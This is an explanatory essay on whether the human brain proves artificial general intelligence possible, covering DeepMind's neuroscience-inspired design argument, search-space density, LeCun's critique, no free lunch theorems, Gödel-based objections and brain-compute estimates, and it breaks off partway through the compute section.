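# The Human Brain as an Existence Proof for Artificial General Intelligence, and the Size of the Search Space

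## The argument that AI designers should search near the brain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an artificial system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Such a system could learn a new job, hold a conversation, plan a year ahead or come up with a theory, roughly as people do. AI researchers often call the human brain an existence proof for AGI because it is an example of general intelligence, which shows that general intelligence is possible. The proof doesn't establish how hard AGI is to build, how many other designs would work, or whether copying the brain is a sensible way to start.

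In *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Demis Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick briefly argued for starting with the brain. All four worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Hassabis co-founded. Their premise was that human-level AI is hard to build because the "search space of possible solutions is vast and likely only very sparsely populated". A search space is the set of all candidate designs under some stated description, so they meant that probably very few of the many things one could build would be intelligent. They argued that this makes it more useful to examine the human brain, "the only existing proof that such an intelligence is even possible".

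The argument contains three claims, and each could be true without the others:

1. Possibility: general intelligence can exist, because the brain has it.
2. Rarity: working designs make up a tiny share of a vast space.
3. Advice: designers should therefore study the brain.

The claim that general intelligence is possible is the best supported of these, although extending it from living tissue to computers takes a further step. The AI researcher Yann LeCun also denies that human intelligence is general, as The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS* reported. The authors assumed that general intelligence is rare among possible designs and did not estimate how rare. Their argument depends mostly on whether the advice to search near the brain follows from these claims.

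They were fairly modest about how closely designers should follow that advice. They called biological plausibility "a guide, not a strict requirement", and said that from an engineer's point of view, all that matters is what works. But they also expected ideas from neuroscience to become "increasingly indispensable" in closing the gap between machines and people, which is a much stronger claim than that the brain is worth studying.

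### Which parts of the brain to imitate

Advice to study the brain is vague unless it specifies what to borrow, which could be the brain's goals, its algorithms, its layout of regions, or its actual cells and connections. Hassabis and colleagues chose the level to imitate using a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that one has to understand a complex biological system at three levels. The computational level is the system's goal, or the problem it solves. The algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, including how it represents information. The implementation level is the physical material that carries out the procedure.

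For example, the goal of a shop till is to total the prices. Its algorithm might be to add the digits column by column and carry, or to convert the prices to binary first. Its implementation might be gears, transistors or a clerk with a pencil. Someone building a better till has to know the goal and would benefit from knowing the algorithm, but can mostly ignore the implementation.

The DeepMind researchers wanted to learn about the brain's goals and algorithms, and had little interest in how its cells carry them out. They argued that insights about goals and algorithms transfer from one material to another and leave engineers free to use the strengths of silicon. They contrasted this approach with the Blue Brain Project, which set out to reverse engineer neural circuits in detail, and with neuromorphic computing, whose designers build chips that closely mimic such circuits.

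Moving up Marr's levels makes the engineering easier but weakens the guarantee that the design will work. The brain proves that a particular combination of goal, algorithm and cells works, and a designer who copied all three faithfully could rely on that proof. But nobody has yet seen the algorithm alone, as neuroscientists currently describe it, work on a chip.

From neuroscience at these levels they wanted new ideas and a check on old ones. If neuroscientists find that some piece of biological computation is critical to a cognitive function, that piece becomes an excellent candidate for an artificial system. And if they find the brain using an algorithm that engineers already have, that is strong support for the algorithm as a component of a general intelligence. The check was supposed to guide budgets as well. Suppose a laboratory has an algorithm that underperforms, and then learns that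 it is central to how the brain functions. The authors inferred that more engineering effort on it would probably pay off. Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick (2017), in *AI and Neuroscience*, a summary for a general audience, put the point more cautiously: a match with the brain suggests that an approach "may be on the right track". (They also listed methods, experience replay among them, that DeepMind credits to neuroscience.)

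A match is good evidence, though, only if the brain's methods are more likely than others to work in a machine. Some of those methods may be ways of coping with slow signals or a small energy supply, and computers don't have either problem in the same form.

### Four positions from 2012

Hassabis believed that AI designers should search near the brain years before he published the argument. The Kurzweil Library's *A new blueprint for artificial general intelligence* (2010) reported his view that "it would be crazy to ignore the brain as a blueprint". In February 2012, *Nature* marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth by asking four people whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. In that forum, *Turing centenary* (2012), Brooks and Hassabis took opposite sides, while Dennis Bray and Amnon Shashua each objected to something different.

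Hassabis's contribution already included both uses of neuroscience. He gave grid cells, which animals use for navigation, and the layered processing of vision as examples of structures that might inspire new algorithms. He complained that AI researchers had mostly ignored the brain as a source of such ideas, and wanted them to run neuroscience experiments themselves. He wrote nothing there about working designs being rare, so the advice seems to predate the rarity premise.

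Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that this advice is circular. Turing modelled his 1936 machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled networks of neurons as logic gates, and computational neuroscientists have treated the brain as a computer ever since. A designer who now tries to copy the brain is therefore copying a model of it that computer science has already shaped. Brooks called this an intellectual cul-de-sac and thought new models would have to come from somewhere else. He accepted that intelligent machines are possible, but worried that nobody can yet describe how the brain produces intelligence without distorting it.

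Bray, a physiologist at Cambridge, recommended copper and silicon for building ever more intelligent and dexterous machines, but other materials for reproducing the human brain, with its sense of self. His example of an intelligent machine was Watson, the IBM computer that had beaten two human contestants at the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011 and whose internal workings were in no way based on the brain. To show what models of the brain leave out, he pointed to the synapse, the junction between two neurons, which contains hundreds of different proteins but which modellers represent with a single line of code. Bray (2011), in *Brain vs. Machine*, had already said that there is "every reason to be optimistic" about machines performing human mental functions. He therefore accepted that such machines are possible, but rejected the advice to search near the brain for anyone whose goal is capability.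 He also doubted that the top two of Marr's levels contain everything that matters. No one knew how to reproduce emotion, creativity or consciousness in a machine, and he took this as a sign that the microchip lacks something important.

Shashua, a computer scientist who co-founded the driver-assistance company Mobileye, didn't expect the best algorithm for a brain to be the best one for a computer. His objection bears most directly on the algorithmic level, where Hassabis wanted to work. He estimated that signals travel five or six orders of magnitude more slowly in the brain than in a modern processor. The brain compensates with layers of parallel processing, while a computer has speed and practically unlimited memory, which favour other strategies. For example, the chess machine Deep Blue evaluated some 200 million moves per second, and Mobileye's pedestrian detector learned from millions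 of pictures, far more than a person needs. Shashua still granted that an intimate understanding of the brain's algorithms would let AI grow "in leaps and bounds".

Nobody in the forum disputed rarity, and nobody offered evidence for it either.

### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Hassabis still treats the brain as an existence proof, but he has since used it to define AGI. In July 2025, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he set the bar for AGI at matching the cognitive functions of the brain, and gave a 50% chance of reaching it by 2030. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he told James Manyika, a Google executive, that AGI means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind, because the brain is "the only existence proof that we know of so far". He said nobody will know for sure that a machine is fully general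 until it matches everything the brain's architecture can do.

The 2017 argument treated the brain as a source of designs, but this later version treats it as a standard for deciding when the work is finished, which one can accept without taking any advice about design. Hassabis told Manyika that today's foundation models, the large networks behind current chatbots, will form the backbone of any future AGI, perhaps with a few more breakthroughs. He went further at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial Generative Intelligence may be on horizon in 5-10 years*, he said that researchers had used some of the brain's principles but ended up with "a very different type of system". He hasn't dropped the advice altogether. In another interview, which Versolexis transcribed, he suggested that machines that can't keep learning after training may need something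 like the replay of memories in sleep.

### How vast the space is

The size of a search space depends on how one describes the candidates. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Its architecture is the fixed layout of the units and their connections, and its weights are the adjustable numbers that training sets. Take a network with a billion weights, small by current standards, and store each weight in 16 bits. One weight then has 2^16 = 65,536 possible settings. The whole network has

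2^(16 × 1,000,000,000) = 2^16,000,000,000 ≈ 10^4,816,000,000.

That number has about 4.8 billion digits, while the number of positions in the board game Go, which Hassabis puts at 10^170, has 171 digits.

The same project can also be described as a choice among three kinds of layer, four depths and four widths, with the weights left to training. That makes 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 candidates, and a well-funded laboratory could try them all. If the project is instead described as a search over computer programs, there are 2^8,000,000 different one-megabyte files, or about 10^2,400,000.

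None of these counts measures density, the share of candidates that work. Adding another billion weights to the network and connecting them to nothing would square the number of settings without changing the share that work. The count of weight settings also includes the same design many times. Reordering the 1,000 units in a layer, along with their weights, doesn't change how the network behaves, and there are 1,000! such orderings, a number with 2,568 digits.

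Density depends on the description too. If three of the 48 architectures train into something that works, the density in that list is one in sixteen. The density among weight settings could still be extremely small for the same machines. Hassabis and colleagues wrote of "possible solutions" without saying which list they meant. They wanted to borrow algorithms and architectures, so their argument should presumably be judged against a list of those, and the 4.8 billion digits are irrelevant to it.

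### What rarity leaves out

Suppose a fraction p of the candidates works, and a designer picks candidates at random and tests them one by one. Let N be the expected number of tries. The designer makes at least one try, and if it fails, which has probability 1 − p, the expected number of further tries is still N. So N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p. If one candidate in a million works, blind search takes a million tries on average. The chance of success within a million tries is about 63%, and it reaches 95% after roughly three million.

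Now suppose the designer has one working design. The rarity of working designs doesn't make its neighbours more likely to work than other candidates. If working designs are scattered at random through the space, a candidate right beside the known one works with probability p, like any other, and searching there also takes about 1/p tries, however small p is. Winning lottery tickets, for example, are very rare, but ticket 482,117 winning last week is no reason to buy ticket 482,118.

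The advice to search near the brain needs a further premise, and either of two would be enough. One is clustering, meaning that candidates close to a working design are more likely to work than candidates picked at random. The other is that designers can read the known solution and copy it, in which case they hardly need to search. But Bray wrote in 2012 that nobody knew the circuitry of any brain region well enough to reproduce it, and the DeepMind paper set aside copying circuits anyway. The advice therefore depends on clustering at the level of algorithms, which requires that machines that share the brain's algorithms succeed more often than machines that don't.

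Borrowing from the brain might shrink the search. Suppose a design has ten parts with ten options each, and only one of the ten billion combinations works. A designer who learns three of the parts from the brain has ten million combinations left, a thousandfold reduction. This works only if the brain's options are also right for a computer, which Shashua doubted, and only if neuroscientists have described them correctly, which Brooks doubted. If even one of the three borrowed parts is wrong for a computer, none of the remaining ten million combinations will work.

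Hassabis has himself described how structure helps in other searches. An average protein could take roughly 10^300 shapes, but in nature it folds into a specific one. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a plausible shape within seconds because it learned regularities that rule out nearly all the others. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that if a space is uniform, "there's no model to learn that will help you search", and only brute force remains. He thinks natural systems have learnable structure because evolution and other selection processes shaped them.

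The conjecture is reasonable for proteins, and it may well hold for brains as objects of study. Whether designs near the brain also tend to work is a separate question. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 known protein structures. General intelligence has, by Hassabis's own account, one known example, or a family of related ones if animals count. A searcher can learn very little from one example about whether the designs near it would work.

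### When searching near the brain pays

Even if working designs cluster near the brain, searching there can be more expensive than searching elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ordinary trial costs $1 million and works one time in 1,000, while a trial near the brain works one time in 100 but costs $4 million because it needs neuroscience experiments first. The expected cost is 1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion for the ordinary search and 100 × $4 million = $400 million for the search near the brain, so the search near the brain is cheaper. It loses that advantage if its trials cost $10 million each, because they are then ten times as expensive as ordinary trials and ten times as likely to succeed. In general, if ordinary trials succeed with probability p and trials near the brain succeed with probability q, searching near the brain is cheaper as long as each trial there costs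 less than q/p times as much as an ordinary one.

Rarity still has a secondary effect. Since q can't exceed 1, the ratio q/p can't exceed 1/p, so a low density leaves room for a large advantage. If half of all designs work, neuroscience can at most halve the expected number of trials. Rarity also matters if the neuroscience is a single upfront expense. Each trial near the brain then costs the ordinary $1 million, so the expected hundred trials cost $100 million, and a laboratory could spend up to $900 million on the neuroscience beforehand and still break even. If both kinds of success were ten times rarer, that limit would rise to $9 billion. But if q equals p, the laboratory should spend nothing on the neuroscience, however rare success is.

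The comparison also overstates the advantage of searching near the brain, because hardly anyone in AI searches blindly. In a talk at Stanford, published as a transcript by McDowell (2026), Hassabis recalled DeepMind's early attempts to train a system on the video game Pong. The system went months without winning a point, but soon after it won its first, it was winning whole games. Once researchers have some initial success, he said, they can usually build on it. Here too, working designs cluster, this time around a machine that already partly works. If trials near such a machine cost $1 million each and one in 50 succeeded (another invented number), the expected cost would be $50 million, an eighth of the cost of searching near the brain.

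## Whether the brain shows that a computer can be generally intelligent

The brain is an existence proof for AGI only if people are generally intelligent and a computer could do whatever makes them so. Yann LeCun disputes that people are generally intelligent. Other critics accept that they are but doubt that a computer could match them. Some argue that the brain is too complex to model, and others cite a theorem in mathematical logic.

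### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 LeCun told the podcast The Information Bottleneck that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, because people use it to mean human-level intelligence, and human intelligence is specialised. He argued that we are "general in all of the problems that we can imagine", but that there are many problems we can't imagine (quoted in Sullivan, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*). His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they lack the memory to search the tree of possible moves.

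Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reported. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined universal intelligence in 2007 as the ability to achieve goals in all computable environments, meaning every environment that a program could simulate. Hassabis used general intelligence to mean an architecture that can in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thought that brains qualify, though he accepted that any finite system has to specialise somewhat in practice. He was impressed that people had invented chess at all, with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

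LeCun and his co-authors replied in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) that people have neither kind of intelligence. They argued that people can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems because their time, memory and attention are finite, and that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots.

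LeCun's arguments are not an attack on the existence proof. In *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*, Currin (2024) reported from a talk at Columbia University that LeCun hates the term AGI but believes machines can reach human-level intelligence. An engineer who wants to match people needs to assume only that people can learn a range of tasks broad enough to be a sensible target. LeCun's arguments count against the existence proof only if they refute that assumption.

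### Counting the tasks a brain could do

LeCun's most precise argument is a count from an older interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. He supposes that each fibre is either on or off, so that the brain receives a string of a million bits, and considers only tasks with a yes-or-no answer, such as telling whether a cat is in view.

With two fibres there are four possible patterns. A yes-or-no task assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2^4 = 16 tasks. Three fibres have eight patterns, which makes 2^8 = 256 tasks. In general, n fibres have 2^n patterns and 2^(2^n) tasks. For a million fibres,

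patterns = 2^1,000,000 ≈ 10^301,030

tasks = 2^(2^1,000,000) ≈ 2^(10^301,030).

(In the transcript LeCun puts the number of tasks at two to the one million, which is actually the number of patterns. The correct figure helps his case.)

Now take a brain with 10^14 synapses. Allow 10 bits for the strength of each synapse and 37 bits to identify each of the two neurons it joins, which is enough to number 86 billion neurons. That makes 84 bits per synapse and 8.4 × 10^15 bits in all, or fewer than 10^16. This description can therefore distinguish at most 2^(10^16) brains. If each one carries out a single yes-or-no task on the signals from the eye, the share of tasks that some brain could do is at most

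2^(10^16) / 2^(10^301,030) = 2^(10^16 − 10^301,030).

Subtracting 10^16 from a number with about 301,000 digits barely changes it, so the share is about one in 2^(10^301,030). This is much smaller than LeCun's phrase "a tiny sliver" suggests.

But by the same count, no machine that anyone could build would be general either. A computer that stored one bit on each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe could hold at most 2^(10^80) different programs, so it could do only a similarly negligible share of the tasks. If nothing in the universe can meet this standard, then failing to meet it is not evidence of a limitation specific to people.

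Nearly all the missing tasks are also ones that nobody could set. A typical one is a list of 2^1,000,000 arbitrary answers with no shorter description, so there isn't enough matter to write it down. The tasks people care about are very unusual by comparison. The Poggio Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argues that any function a computer can evaluate efficiently breaks down into simpler functions that each take few inputs, and that this structure is why the world is learnable.

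The count also covers only a brain that receives the signals and nothing else, but we can also give a person a new rule and a pencil. For example, probably nobody could see at a glance whether an odd number of the million fibres are on, but anyone who can count could work it out from a printout in about 280 hours, at one digit per second.

LeCun's other example in the interview is a thought experiment in which a surgeon cuts the optic nerve and reconnects the fibres in a random but fixed order. Signals from neighbouring points in a scene would then arrive far apart in the visual cortex, where neurons connect mostly to their neighbours. LeCun is sure that vision would never develop to its normal quality, even if the operation were done in infancy. He may well be right, and if so, the visual cortex is specialised for a world in which nearby things belong together. But a scientist with recordings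 from all the fibres could still work out the order. Neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so she could look for signals that tend to be similar and use them to rebuild the picture. The modest claim is about what people can do, and she could do this even though her visual cortex couldn't.

He also suggested that the world may contain structure that people aren't equipped to notice. Physicists describe a gas by a few numbers, such as its pressure and temperature, and treat what they don't know about its molecules as heat. Some other mind could find obvious patterns in those molecules. That is a good reason to expect machines to do things people can't, but it doesn't reduce the range of things people can do.

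### The no free lunch theorem

LeCun's paper and Hassabis's reply both appeal to a theorem about search. Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* showed that all algorithms that search for a function's highest or lowest value perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible functions.

Let X be a finite set of candidates and let f be a function that gives each candidate one of a finite set of scores. An algorithm looks at m different candidates, and it can choose each one in light of the scores it has already seen. Call the resulting list of scores d. Then for any two algorithms a and b and any list d,

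Σ_f P(d | f, m, a) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, b),

where the sum runs over every function from candidates to scores.

For example, with three candidates that each score 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. One algorithm evaluates candidate 1 and then candidate 2. Another starts with candidate 3, then evaluates candidate 1 if the score was 0 and candidate 2 if it was 1. Each algorithm gets the scores 0, 0 under exactly two of the eight functions, and the same is true of 0, 1 and 1, 0 and 1, 1. Using the first score to choose the next candidate gains nothing, because the scores found so far carry no information about the others.

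The theorem depends on giving every function equal weight. A version for learning makes the same assumption. Averaged over all possible ways of labelling examples yes or no, every learner is right on 50% of the examples it hasn't seen. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how strange this assumption is. If all sequences of sky colours were equally likely, a thousand years of blue skies would give no reason to expect blue rather than green tomorrow.

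Real problems don't look like draws from that distribution. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) measured this by compression in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The chance that a random string of bits can be shortened by 100 bits or more is at most 2^(−99), or less than one in 10^29. Yet the researchers compressed the labels of most of the real datasets they tried by far more than chance would allow. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still learned, although the tables had no spatial layout. The researchers argue that real data and neural networks share a bias towards simple patterns, which lets one kind of learner do well on many kinds of problem.

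The theorem does count against universal intelligence, and Goldfeder and colleagues are right to use it to reject definitions of AGI that cover anything computable. But nobody who makes the modest claim thinks that people do well on average over all possible functions. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a system with finite energy can't spread it over infinitely many tasks, so a machine that predicts how proteins fold and also folds laundry will probably do worse at each than a specialist. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't settle it. As their paper acknowledges, learning two tasks together can help or hurt, depending on how much structure they share. In *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*, Wolpert and Macready concluded from their result that a searcher needs to exploit knowledge of the problem. A brain comes with a good deal of knowledge about the physical world.

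Goldfeder and colleagues also raise a complaint about circularity, saying that AI researchers define generality in human terms and then hold up humans as the perfect example. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* summarises a reasonable answer, that people can recognise clear cases of general intelligence without knowing its exact boundaries. Humans are a clear case, while a pocket calculator clearly lacks general intelligence, however well it calculates. The existence proof could also drop the word "general" and refer only to the range of things people can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues keep that range in their own proposed target, a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and also learn useful tasks that humans can't.

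### Brains as approximate Turing machines

Hassabis defended a stronger claim than the modest one, that brains and AI foundation models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer, with a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape. No brain has unlimited memory, so a person only approximates one, using plenty of paper in place of the tape.

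But this is a low standard. A 1980s home computer would also meet it if one kept adding storage, and nobody thinks such a machine is generally intelligent. Running a supplied program is also much easier than learning the program from data.

No computable learner can learn everything computable. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, we can build a sequence by running the predictor at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. Extra time, memory and data don't help. So Hassabis's claim, taken literally, is false of foundation models, and also of brains if they are computable.

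Nobody is likely to meet such a sequence by accident. Hassabis gave better evidence in the same exchange: people learned to play chess and design the 747, though evolution could not have selected anyone for either. Goldfeder and colleagues respond that Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, isn't objectively good at chess, because it is easy to write a program that beats him. But people can learn a task even if a specialist does it better. A machine that learned chess as well as Carlsen, and also everything else people learn, would meet almost anyone's idea of AGI.

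### From tissue to software

The modest claim therefore holds, but it is a claim about people. An existence proof shows only that the kind of thing that exists is possible, and a computer running a program is a different kind of thing from a brain. Strictly, the existence of brains doesn't even prove that someone could grow one in a vat, since a thing may be possible by one route and impossible by another. Simulating many things in software also doesn't produce them, just as simulating a rainstorm doesn't produce rain.

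Rapaport (2023) argued in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that simulated cognition, unlike simulated rain, can be the real thing, because cognition consists of handling information. A simulated calculator that multiplies 17 by 23 gets 391, the same answer a physical calculator gives. A plan or a proof works equally well whether it comes from a brain or a program. This argument covers abilities, which are what AGI requires, and leaves open whether the program would have experiences.

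The step from brain tissue to software therefore needs the premise that a computer can carry out the processes that give people their abilities. The usual support for this premise is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. It holds that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If a brain is such a system, a computer could simulate it, and the simulation would have the brain's abilities. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, but an ordinary one can do the same calculations, possibly far more slowly. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) defends the related view that no machine, however intelligent, will ever compute a function that no Turing machine can compute. If physics imposes that limit, brains are subject to it too.

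The principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. It fits what physicists know so far, which is a reason to accept it provisionally.

### The argument that nobody can model a brain

One can accept that the brain is purely physical and still deny that AGI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, do so in a defence of their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. Rapaport, a colleague of Smith's at the University at Buffalo, reconstructed the book's argument in roughly these steps:

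1. AI consists of using mathematics to model the functions of the brain.
2. The brain is a complex system.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
4. It is mathematically impossible to build a model that predicts how a complex system will behave.
5. AGI is therefore impossible.

They define a complex system as one whose parts depend on one another and on their surroundings, and which keeps evolving and never settles into equilibrium. Most importantly, it is non-ergodic, meaning that following one case for a long time does not give the same average as looking at many cases at once.

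They illustrate the difference with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players should grow by 5% a round. But a typical player wins once for each loss, which multiplies their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If players start with $100, their expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because a few of them win enormous amounts, while the median player has 52 cents.

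Landgrebe and Smith think this undermines machine learning. A learner's score on its training data predicts its later performance only if the later data come from the same distribution. They argue that human behaviour and the human environment keep changing, so no sample of the past can represent the future. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023), an earlier reply to a critic, compares the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which only partially emulates the weather.

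They claim that nobody can get the right model of a brain, because that would require the equations and starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles, along with those of the environment that constantly affects them. They don't claim that a computer would be unable to run such a model. Their claim is about what people can find out, while the existence proof is about what is possible. Both could be true, since there might be a program for general intelligence that nobody will ever write. In that case, the existence proof would be of no use to an engineer.

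Rapaport's main reply is that they confuse two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, or that no method could ever exist. They assert the second and compare AGI to the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no program can solve that problem, but they have no comparable proof about AGI. They rely on the limits of known mathematics and on the opinions of leading scientists that a breakthrough is impossible, and Rapaport notes that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

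I find his objection to the third step more damaging, since it works even if complex systems really are impossible to model fully.

Rapaport says a program simulates an ability if it produces the same results by any method, and emulates it if it also follows the same procedure. AGI only needs to simulate what the brain does. People differ, so there is no generic brain to copy, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within the human range. Rapaport says Landgrebe and Smith's argument overlooks other methods, much as a proof that no ladder can reach the moon overlooks rockets.

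He also doubts that a machine would need a perfect model of the world. They write that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof. But people drive without it, and a sensible test is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents overall than human drivers. Similarly, a hot-air balloonist doesn't track the atoms in the balloon, and trying to would make her fly worse.

Landgrebe and Smith's own example supports him. The gamble is non-ergodic, but a short program can play it well by betting a quarter of its wealth each round. A win then multiplies its wealth by 1.125 and a loss by 0.9. A win and a loss together multiply it by 1.0125, so the median player turns $100 into about $186 over 100 rounds. Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple case doesn't generalise to real complex systems, and they are right that the program's author knew the odds. But they also say that the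 human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. So a finite physical system can cope with a non-ergodic world, and if machines can't, the reason must be something other than non-ergodicity.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that engineers would need a model first. But evolution produced brains without one, and engineers train neural networks without first writing down a model of the finished network. They count the trained network itself as a model that fits only past data. But people also learn from the past and have to act in a future that differs from it.

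Rapaport's reply refutes a proof that AGI is impossible, but it does not prove that AGI is possible. He treats how much of cognition a computer can carry out as an open research question.

### Predicting a brain and matching its abilities

Much of the argument from complexity concerns prediction. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows why prediction is the wrong test. Its motion is chaotic, so tiny errors grow quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that an error of a millionth of a degree in its measured starting position doubles every second. After 20 seconds the error is about one degree, and soon afterwards the forecast is useless. Measuring the starting position a million times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 seconds.

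No computer can predict the position of a particular double pendulum for long. But a simulated pendulum still swings, tumbles and pauses as a real one does, and a viewer who saw only the two traces couldn't tell which was which. If a second real pendulum were released from almost the same position, its motion would also diverge from the first one's, but it would still be a double pendulum.

If brains are chaotic, nobody will be able to predict what a particular person will say next week. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to copy an individual so exactly that the copy makes the same choices, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building a machine that can hold a conversation. Landgrebe and Smith object that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system. But people are intelligent even though each human life is also only one such path.

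### Gödel's theorem and the Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose raised a more fundamental objection, that no program could match human reasoning, even one we didn't have to search for. Lucas published his version in 1961, and Penrose developed his in books from 1989 onwards.

They start from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a machine could apply, and it is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. For any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, there is a sentence G that F can't prove. G is constructed to be true exactly when F can't prove it, so if F is consistent, G is true.

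Suppose that some program captures everything a human mathematician can prove, and let F be the corresponding formal system. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true. But F can't prove G, so the mathematician can do something the program can't, which contradicts the supposition. Lucas and Penrose concluded that no program captures human mathematical ability, and Penrose also suggested that the brain relies on physics that no computer can simulate.

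The standard answer is that Gödel's reasoning shows the mathematician only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove that conditional statement too. To know that G itself is true, she has to know that F is consistent. If F describes all her own reasoning, she would have to know that her reasoning never leads to a contradiction, and real mathematicians make mistakes.

Turing had made much the same point in the 1940s about an earlier argument from Gödel. According to *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), he objected that the argument assumes a machine that never makes mistakes, which "is not a requirement for intelligence".

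The same reply works against later formal versions of the argument. Savelyev (2018), in *Non-computability of human intelligence*, argues that in a certain idealised setting, at least some person can't be both computable by a Turing machine and sound in a specific sense, which roughly means not asserting falsehoods. He takes this as evidence against computability, but one can equally reject the assumption of soundness, since people don't seem to be sound.

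*Strong Determinism vs. Computability* replies to Turing that the natural way to model a machine that makes mistakes is to let it make random choices, and that such machines have the same limits as ordinary ones. This is correct, but it only restates that machines have limits. To show that people are not machines, one would also have to show that people don't have these limits, and nobody has found a mathematician who can reliably settle every question that such machines cannot.

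### What the brain establishes by itself

The brain shows, without any added premise, that a finite physical system can have the full human range of abilities. Such a system needs neither unlimited memory nor the ability to learn every possible function, and no law of physics forbids it. Human reproduction also shows that nature can make more such systems from the same materials. This is encouraging but not conclusive evidence that one could be built from other materials.

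Extending the result to computers requires the premise that cognition can be computed, which in its weakest form is almost trivially true. There are about 100^1,000 = 10^2,000 possible text conversations of up to 1,000 characters typed on a keyboard with 100 symbols. A table could list a sensible human reply to each, and a simple program could look the replies up. The program would match a person's replies in conversations of that length even if Penrose were right about the physics of the brain. But the table would have vastly more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe, so its possibility in principle doesn't help an engineer.

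The argument therefore needs a stronger premise, that a computer of a size people could build can do the useful work of the brain's cells at a reasonable speed. The brain is some evidence for this, because it does that work in a small space with a limited number of parts. None of the objections above shows that the premise is false. But the size of the computer required depends on how much computation the cells do and how much of that computation intelligence needs.

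## Using the brain to estimate the computing power AGI needs

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, learns what an adult knows in a few decades, and grows from a genome that holds less data than a DVD. It therefore puts an upper bound on the resources that general intelligence requires. Forecasters have tried to convert these resources into an amount of computing, which they usually measure in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s means operations per second.

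*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020) compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one bridge exists. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough, though a better design might need far fewer. If it is made of steel, the planner must first work out how many bricks could replace the steel. The brain is like the steel bridge because neurons don't perform floating-point operations (FLOP).

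### Estimating the brain's FLOP/s

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, attempted the conversion for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when AI might match people. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons. A neuron signals by sending an electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and Carlsmith thinks an average neuron spikes between 0.1 and 1 times per second. The number of spikes that reach synapses each second is therefore between

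10^14 × 0.1 = 10^13 and 10^15 × 1 = 10^15.

He allows between 1 and 100 FLOP for the effect of each one, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also counts the computation that determines whether each neuron fires. With 10^11 neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, this gives the same range. The high end would be enough to run equations for the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to think unnecessary.

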